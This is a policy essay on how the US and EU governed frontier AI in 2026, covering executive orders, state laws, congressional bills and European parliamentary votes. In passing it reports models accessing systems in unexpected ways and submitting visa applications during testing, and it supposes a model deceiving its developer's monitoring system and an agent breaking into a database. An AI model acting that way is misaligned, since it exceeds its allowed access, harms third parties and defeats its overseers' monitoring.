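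Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight in other ways. Customers can write it into contracts, and a Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies use compliance with it as a defence. NIST can also revise the framework without a vote in Congress. This suits a fast-moving technology but also makes the framework easier for each new administration to change.

### Biden's order and its reporting duty

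President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), consists mostly of instructions to agencies, but one part placed a duty on companies. That duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

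Developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The order was meant to ensure that officials learned of dangerous abilities before the press reported them, but the government could not use it to block a release.

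The Defense Production Act, the order's legal basis, lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. Companies had to start reporting their safety tests early in 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Critics thought a law meant for mobilising industry was a poor basis for supervising commercial software, but no court ruled on the question. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it.

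Trump ended the duty on his first day back in office. His next order on AI, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), made American dominance in AI official policy and called for an action plan within 180 days.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure and foreign policy. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations". Executive orders pursued the same policy. One restricted which models federal agencies may buy, and another, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), targeted state laws.

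A plan of this kind has no legal force by itself, so agencies must carry it out using their existing powers. Under the plan, the FTC was to review Biden-era orders that burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission accordingly cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool with a feature that could produce fake customer reviews. The commission had made that order a year earlier, under the same statute but different leadership.

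Besides deregulation, the plan called for the government's AI testing centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and it supported research into understanding and controlling AI systems. Those parts became much more important in 2026.

### The June 2026 order on early access

In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could find and exploit flaws in software. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Tews of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that the June order was a response to this "Mythos moment".

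Trump had planned to sign the order in May in front of the heads of AI companies, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how David Sacks, his former AI adviser, telephoned him that morning with objections. Some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing system and slow American companies down. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model before its release. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

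Section 3 of Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA), the main electronic intelligence agency, runs a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks.
2. Its director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
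3. A developer may offer the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of power grids.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools.

Just Security, a legal journal, points out that the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get access to a model, and that the order sets no date for public release. In principle, a model could stay with the government and its partners indefinitely. Many news reports instead described the 30 days as a delay before public release.

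The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service says that this could leave a gap in coverage, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order provides no new money.

The NSA measures what a model can do, which compares well with the AI Act's approach of presuming systemic risk from the amount of computing used in training. However, the NSA's test is secret and covers only cyber capabilities, so it might miss a model that is dangerous chiefly because it could help design a biological virus.

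The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It also notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests and that NIST publish the criteria. This would take more time, but those centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on AI companies for money.

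### The testing centre

A small centre within NIST does the government's civilian AI testing. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and signed further testing agreements in 2026. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

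The agreements gave the government technical access without a statute. The companies had reason to accept them because government testers can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no company has. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements left out some frontier developers and did not require anyone to publish results.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, describes a struggling organisation with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

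Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a similar report from The Information, a news site, that three senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

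Critics fear that political staff could suppress or soften findings that embarrass a favoured company. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, and outsiders have little way to tell while the centre publishes nothing. The Associated Press contrasts the centre with NHTSA, which crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

### The September order and the accord

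On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far more capable than people, but the administration now uses it for AI in general. The older term remains in laws passed by Congress, which an executive order cannot rewrite.

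The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Trump asked the signatories for "tremendous self-policing". The accord has no penalties and sets no dates for its four commitments, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They agreed to the following milestones:

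| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls on its models | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum in-house rules for these controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

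The White House said the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls respond to recent cases in which several companies' models had accessed systems in this way.

An outside auditor with enough access could find failures that a company had missed or preferred to ignore. But the companies only have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The published milestones also set no common standard for auditors and do not require anyone to publish the results. Each company writes its own minimum standards. The commitment on board review is even weaker, because the companies will only "aim" to hold the meeting.

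A broken pledge could still have legal consequences. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor monitors its models, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive, as it did with DoNotPay's. The commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which would be easier for a false claim about an audit than for a missed board meeting. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice-chair of the task force.

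### How voluntary the system is in practice

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the company's Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

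Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The order on early access was not the legal basis for the letter.

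The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, separate from its weights or source code. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also advised that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have had that power in June. A company that used Fable and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

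On 26 June the department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the directive after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures.

The administration asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI agreed and described this as a short-term step while the two sides worked out a repeatable process. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

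The administration went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website during testing. The task force said all AI companies must immediately report such incidents and repair the damage, and called this "not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reproduces the full statement, which refers to national security and the agreement with the companies but names no statute or penalty.

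In December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet*, a weekly briefing from Transformer, that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach. That description conflicts with the text of the June order, which rules out compulsory approval, but it fits what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI much better. A developer that released a model against the government's wishes would not violate the June order, but after the Anthropic letter it would have to expect trouble under export law. Companies with defence contracts or other business before the government have further reasons to comply.

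Transformer's description still goes a little too far. American practice in 2026 is better described as informal approval for the models that worry officials most. The best-documented interventions date from June and July and involve two developers. There is no published rule on whether a third company needs permission, and no court has decided whether the Commerce Department's use of export law was valid.

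This is in some ways stricter than European law, which does not require developers of systemic-risk models to get approval for each release or customer. But a company dealing with the AI Office can read its duties in advance and challenge a decision in court. Frazier and Rozenshtein quote Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, who called the alternative to an orderly American process "opaque and essentially lawless".

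### The case for flexible rules

The strongest argument for the federal approach is its speed. The administration issued an order on AI-enabled hacking within months of the first model that made the threat urgent, and it acted against a reported weakness in Anthropic's safeguards within days. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to postpone part of it. When AI models' abilities change every few months, a government that can act quickly may prevent harm that a better-drafted law would come too late to stop.

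Defenders also trust specialist agencies more than a general AI regulator. FDA staff know how to judge a screening test, and NSA staff know what a serious cyberattack looks like. A new agency would have to recruit people with both kinds of knowledge or borrow them from existing agencies. The argument works well for medical devices and hacking, but does little to address risks that no agency covers. It is also hard to reconcile with the treatment of the testing centre, whose experts have had no permanent director for months.

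Trump told reporters he stopped the May order because the United States is "leading China" and he did not want to endanger the lead. Delay can hurt American companies in that competition. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a 90-day review would make participating companies ship later than others. They also cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months, enough to create a queue at a small testing centre. But unpredictable intervention can also damage American companies' position, because foreign customers who lose access overnight, as Anthropic's did, have reason to look for a supplier elsewhere.

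Finally, defenders want rules to come after evidence of harm. A law written early can miss what matters later, as the first draft of the AI Act missed general-purpose models. American agencies can wait to see which harms occur and then use the law that fits, as the FTC did with DoNotPay. Waiting is sensible where early harms are small and visible, but much less so where the first clear evidence could be a successful attack on a hospital network. The June order itself departs from the principle by seeking access to models before anyone has misused them.

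### Whether pledges and orders can vanish overnight

The obvious objection is that a president can withdraw these measures as quickly as they were introduced. Biden's reporting duty ended in a day, a telephone call stopped the May order, and the export restrictions on Anthropic were imposed and lifted within three weeks. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a new model cannot plan around such sudden changes.

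Defenders can answer that the most important rules are in statutes, not executive orders, and that a president cannot revoke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or the laws behind the FDA and NHTSA. Enforcement varies with the people in charge, as the Rytr case illustrates, but a later administration, a state attorney general or, under some statutes, a private plaintiff can still enforce the law. European rules can also change at short notice, as they did when the EU postponed the high-risk duties. Rules that are easy to withdraw also have some value if officials are likely to get their first attempt at regulating a new technology wrong.

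That answer is convincing for lending, medicine and cars, but not for frontier models. For those, the federal government has little beyond the June order, the testing agreements, the accord and an untested reading of export law. The companies could abandon the accord at any time without being fined. The next president could revoke the June order on the first day in office, or keep it and use the same informal pressure for different purposes.

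In September a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who are more sympathetic to the voluntary approach, also concluded that stability would have to come from Congress.

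## The case for binding American law: the states and Congress

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most capable models to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. Each state can fine a developer that doesn't. People who want binding American law agree that pledges are not enough, but they disagree about whether Congress should build on these state laws or replace them.

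In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, wrote that Congress had failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves and should not repeat the mistake with AI. He wants a law requiring every AI developer to have independent monitors inside the company. A pledge binds only the companies that sign it, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the September accord.

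A statute could also limit what the government does. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June, no AI law defined how dangerous a model had to be before the government could restrict it, how long a restriction could last or how the company could contest it. Congress could settle those questions in advance, so even a developer that dislikes regulation might prefer a statute to another such letter.

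### What the three state laws require

California's law is Senate Bill 53, New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois's is Senate Bill 315. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold in Biden's order, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They target catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures many people or destroys a great deal of property. California's law sets those amounts at more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

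| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers above the same thresholds | Developers above the same computing threshold, with heavier duties for large companies |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Much the same |
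| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |

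The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says the Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits promised in the September accord have no annual schedule.

The main requirement in all three laws is a safety framework. A large developer must explain what it would treat as a catastrophic risk, how it would reduce that risk, how it protects its models' weights from theft, and how it decides whether to use a new model internally. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on such rules among American states and other governments.

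However, each company writes its own framework. A state can punish a developer for breaking its published commitments but cannot make it adopt stricter ones, and none of the three laws allows officials to block a release. These limits are partly a result of Governor Newsom's veto of California's earlier bill in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators responded to the controversy over that bill by moving from liability towards transparency. The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The published documents may matter more than the fines, because employees, journalists and people bringing lawsuits can compare those documents with what a company did.

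Complying with all three laws at once should not be difficult. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that its model has deceived the developer's monitoring system in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The state laws count this deception as a critical safety incident, so the developer would have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March and California by 16 March. It could meet every deadline by sending all three states a report within 72 hours.

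### The fight over preemption

Congress came close to blocking laws like these before any of them existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The moratorium covered AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, so it would have blocked state laws on hiring software as well as rules for frontier developers. It would have exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use.

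The moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget. To get around this, the Senate Commerce Committee made compliance with the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Negotiators later cut the moratorium from ten years to five. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, helped negotiate that compromise but then abandoned it because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

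Republican leaders tried again late in the year, through the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some of their broadband funding.

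The order pressures states but cannot cancel their laws. To cancel one, the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. State attorneys general objected to the campaign, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), and unions opposed it too. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act later in December.

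### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the next proposal on 4 June 2026, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have set federal rules for frontier developers in exchange for suspending some state laws for three years.

The federal rules largely copied those of the states. The main addition was a system of licensed auditors called independent verification organisations. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's passage and again every six months, and give it access to unredacted documents. The draft allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. But its definition of a critical safety incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer's monitoring system.

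For three years, no state could have enforced a law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. States could still have enforced general laws and laws on how companies sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not clearly separate development from use. States could probably have enforced a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public, but they might not have been able to enforce one that required changes to the model's training.

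Sources disagree about whether the draft would have overridden the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that they would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, thought they were the laws most likely to be overridden, and the law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the draft could override them. Their reading is better, because laws written for the companies that train frontier models are the clearest examples of laws on model development.

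House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Critics complained that it would make federal rules the maximum states could require instead of a minimum they could build on, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The legal scholar Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

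Rep. Lori Trahan's office defended the draft as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". Its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains that state attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the Justice Department and received the companies' confidential reports. This is a good answer to people who fear that an administration friendly to AI companies would leave the law unenforced, but it does not help a state that thinks the rules are too weak.

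### The FRONTIER Act in July and in November

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would have created a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department, kept the licensed auditors, and allowed the government to stop a dangerous model in an emergency:

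1. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).
2. The secretary can suspend or limit the model's development, release or internal use.
3. A provisional order lapses after about 45 days. A final order generally lasts up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it, according to PolicyRisk, a service that tracks bills.

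The July bill also narrowed the preemption. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risks. States would have kept their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. This change led Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to support the bill.

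Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that this narrower preemption had no end date, whereas the June version would have expired after three years. The group also criticised the bill for letting developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed its dangers. The government could intervene only after a company with a commercial interest in the release had decided.

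Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under current law.

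On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, dropping the concession that had made the bill attractive to supporters of a single national standard. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said they are still talking. July news coverage of a bipartisan FRONTIER Act that overrides state law therefore does not describe the bill as it stood in December.

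### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI compared

Two stronger proposals appeared at about the same time. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a 4 December comparison, Hashim and colleagues found that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

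| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat | One Democrat | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Release of a new model | Allowed unless the government blocks it | Only with approval | Allowed if the model meets the standards, unless the commerce secretary blocks it |
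| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

A developer that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Licensing should reduce this problem, since a regulator can withdraw the licence of an auditor that overlooks obvious dangers. Supporters of private auditors also expect them to adapt faster than a government agency. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to Capitol Releases, an archive of congressional press statements. But auditors competing for customers could also gain business by being lenient, so a lot would depend on how closely the regulator watches them.

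Government evaluators do not depend on developers for fees, and they can use classified information. But it is hard to find enough of them, because the existing testing centre has a small budget and turnover among its directors. Without much more money and some protection from political interference, evaluators under the SAFE AI Act might be too few to test every important model before its developer starts using it internally.

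MONITOR's licensing system would give the government the most control over a release. It would also make delays more harmful, because a slow regulator could keep a safe model off the market by failing to reach a decision. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, delay favours the developer, because the government must find a reason to intervene.

Hashim and colleagues describe liability rules and start dates only for the SAFE AI Act, which they consider the strongest of the three. The act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, if a customer asked an AI agent to research competitors and the agent broke into another company's database, the developer would be liable to that company.

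The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these proposals to deal directly with the speed of AI development. The government's testing centre could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much computing power and other resources they put into new models. It could also require meaningful human oversight of development. Together these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Some researchers fear that such research could become too fast for people to supervise.

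The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later, or in September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. The delay would give the regulator time to write standards and hire staff, which might spare companies the uncertainty that late standards caused in Europe. It would also leave several generations of models outside the ordinary testing rules.

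### One national standard or freedom for the states

The best reason for a single national standard is that a developer trains a frontier model once and offers it to customers everywhere, so it cannot easily make one version for Illinois and another for Texas. A strict rule in one large state can therefore become the rule for the whole country, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. The dangers are also national, and a state government has no classified information about foreign hackers and no intelligence agency to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. When Obernolte's office introduced the July bill, it argued for one national framework in place of a patchwork of state laws.

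The patchwork argument is weak for the three current frontier laws because they are so similar. A company that met the Illinois audit requirement and the shorter reporting deadline would have little more to do in California. The argument would be much stronger if states required different tests or gave conflicting instructions about whether a model could be released.

Supporters of state freedom can point out that the states have enacted binding rules for frontier developers while Congress has discussed drafts. The states have also learned from each other, as Illinois did when it added audits to California's framework. Virginia is now studying a licensing system for auditors. If a federal law had frozen state rules in 2025, none of this would have happened, and Congress would have had no working examples to copy. State officials are also independent of the White House and can enforce their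 own laws when a president prefers voluntary pledges.

A federal floor would keep most of these advantages. Every developer would have to meet the national minimum, and states could go further. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, its Republican sponsor, also wants Utah and other states to be able to set their own safeguards. Companies might still face conflicting rules, but Congress could deal with particular conflicts as they arise.

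Preemption would be easier to justify after a federal regulator had shown that it could test models competently and enforce its decisions. Until then, states would be giving up existing laws in exchange for a federal agency that has not been created. A time limit like the one in the June draft would at least have forced Congress to reconsider preemption after three years.

### What Democratic control of Congress could change

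Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by the end of the current Congress expire, so the sponsors of FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI would have to reintroduce them.

The majority party chooses committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings and votes. A Democratic majority could advance the new proposals and keep a broad moratorium on state laws from reaching the floor. It could also order officials and company executives to testify, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas. Committees could ask about the testing centre's unpublished research, or what legal advice the Commerce Department had before it restricted Anthropic's models. These investigations don't need the president's signature, but the administration can resist demands for documents and leave the courts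 to settle the dispute.

Passing a law is much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the 100-member Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need Republican support to get a bill to Trump. If he vetoed it, they would need two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Senate exceeded that margin when it voted 99–1 to reject the moratorium, but getting that many senators to agree on how a new regulator should work would be harder than getting them to reject a proposal.

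Democrats could attach AI provisions to a spending or defence bill that Trump wants to sign. He could still veto the whole bill. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal legal protections for social media companies. Congress overrode that veto, but the bill had strong support in both parties for reasons unrelated to technology. A spending bill could also raise the testing centre's budget, a smaller request than a new licensing system, but the administration would still run the centre and choose its leaders.

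Trump might not veto every AI safety bill. His administration has intervened in the release of several models, and a statute could give it clearer authority to do so. But he has campaigned against state AI laws, so he might demand preemption in return for his signature. Democrats would have less reason to accept than Trahan had in June, because the state laws will stay in force if the talks fail. A compromise might limit preemption to the subjects the federal law covers, as the July FRONTIER Act did, and add an end date. If Congress and the president cannot agree on a deal like this, frontier developers will still be regulated mainly by California, New York and Illinois, unless the administration persuades a court to strike those laws down.

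## The European left: defending the AI Act while calling it too weak

Most left-wing members of the European Parliament voted for the AI Act in 2024, and since 2025 they have defended it against businesses and governments that want to loosen it. Many of them also think the Act does too little for workers, migrants and people under police surveillance. Members who held both views had to choose between them when voting on a finished compromise, and the left divided over both the Act and its 2026 amendment.

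### How the three groups voted

The Socialists and Democrats (S&D) are the largest of Parliament's three left-wing groups. The Greens/European Free Alliance group combines green parties with regionalists and a few members of the Pirate Party, which campaigns for digital rights. The Left group includes France Insoumise and Germany's Die Linke.

The official roll-call, compiled in HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, shows almost unanimous support for the Act among Socialists and heavy opposition in The Left. The split over the Digital Omnibus was similar, though more Socialists and Greens dissented (HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*). Between the two votes, the Socialists, the Greens and The Left all voted unanimously for a resolution on software that manages workers (HowTheyVote.eu's *Digitalisation, artificial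 intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*).

| Votes for, against and abstaining | AI Act, 13 March 2024 | Resolution on algorithmic management, 17 December 2025 | Digital Omnibus on AI, 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists and Democrats | 129, 0, 1 | 125, 0, 0 | 114, 4, 11 |
| Greens/EFA | 58, 6, 0 | 48, 0, 0 | 35, 2, 9 |
| The Left | 4, 21, 4 | 41, 0, 0 | 8, 31, 2 |
| Whole Parliament | 523, 46, 49 | 451, 45, 153 | 423, 57, 174 |

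The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against the Act in 2024 and 31 of the 57 votes against its amendment. These votes were consistent because the group's members thought the Act was too weak and that the amendment would weaken it further.

### The reasons they gave in 2024

The S&D group said its members were the main reason the Act passed, according to Brussels Signal's *Digital enforcer Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* (2024). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist and one of the two members who steered the Act through Parliament, said it would protect "the rights of workers and citizens", according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024).

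The Greens welcomed the Act but had reservations. In a Greens/EFA press release, Sergey Lagodinsky credited the group with bans on monitoring the emotions of students and employees and on some predictive policing, but wished the limits on facial recognition were stronger. His colleague Kim van Sparrentak recalled the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on a risk-scoring program, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. She said the Act would stop people from being so helpless against a computer again.

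The Act lost some votes within the Greens' own group because it let police use facial recognition in public places. Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party announced that the group's Pirate members would not support it. Parliament had originally wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in those places.

Cornelia Ernst, who followed the Act for The Left, made the same objection in the group's *Strasbourg Focus* (2024). She welcomed the provisions protecting employees but said a long list of exceptions had undone the ban. She also complained that the Act would permit emotion recognition and predictive policing. The Act does let police and border authorities use emotion recognition under its high-risk rules, but it bans the practice at work and in schools. It also bans some predictive policing.

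The groups also disagreed about what lobbying had achieved. In The Left's podcast episode *The EU's AI Act*, Ernst and Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying, discussed Big Tech's influence on the law. In its summary of the episode, The Left describes the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft coming to Brussels and calls the result a "rush job" that puts profits first. Van Sparrentak said the Greens had largely won the fight against this lobbying, since the largest models would face compulsory testing. The duties on those models survived, which supports her account but doesn't show how strict they would have been without the lobbying.

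### The compromise of June 2026

Before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, more than 40 associations asked it to leave the AI Act alone. They included the consumer federation BEUC and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported their argument that there was no credible evidence deregulation was necessary.

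Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). In the June debate on the final deal, both the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" (Pisonero Hernández, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*), but they welcomed the new ban on "nudification" apps. Most Greens then voted for the deal, while most of The Left voted against it.

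The Greens explained their vote as damage limitation. Van Sparrentak said in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* that they had kept deregulation "to a minimum" and given European industry clear dates. The group had conceded that AI in machinery would follow separate rules, but it said negotiators had blocked further demands from German industry (Greens/EFA, *AI trilogue*, 2026). Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian negotiator for the S&D, went further, telling Parliament that the deal had not weakened the rules on transparency, supervision or fundamental rights, as Fakti.bg reported.

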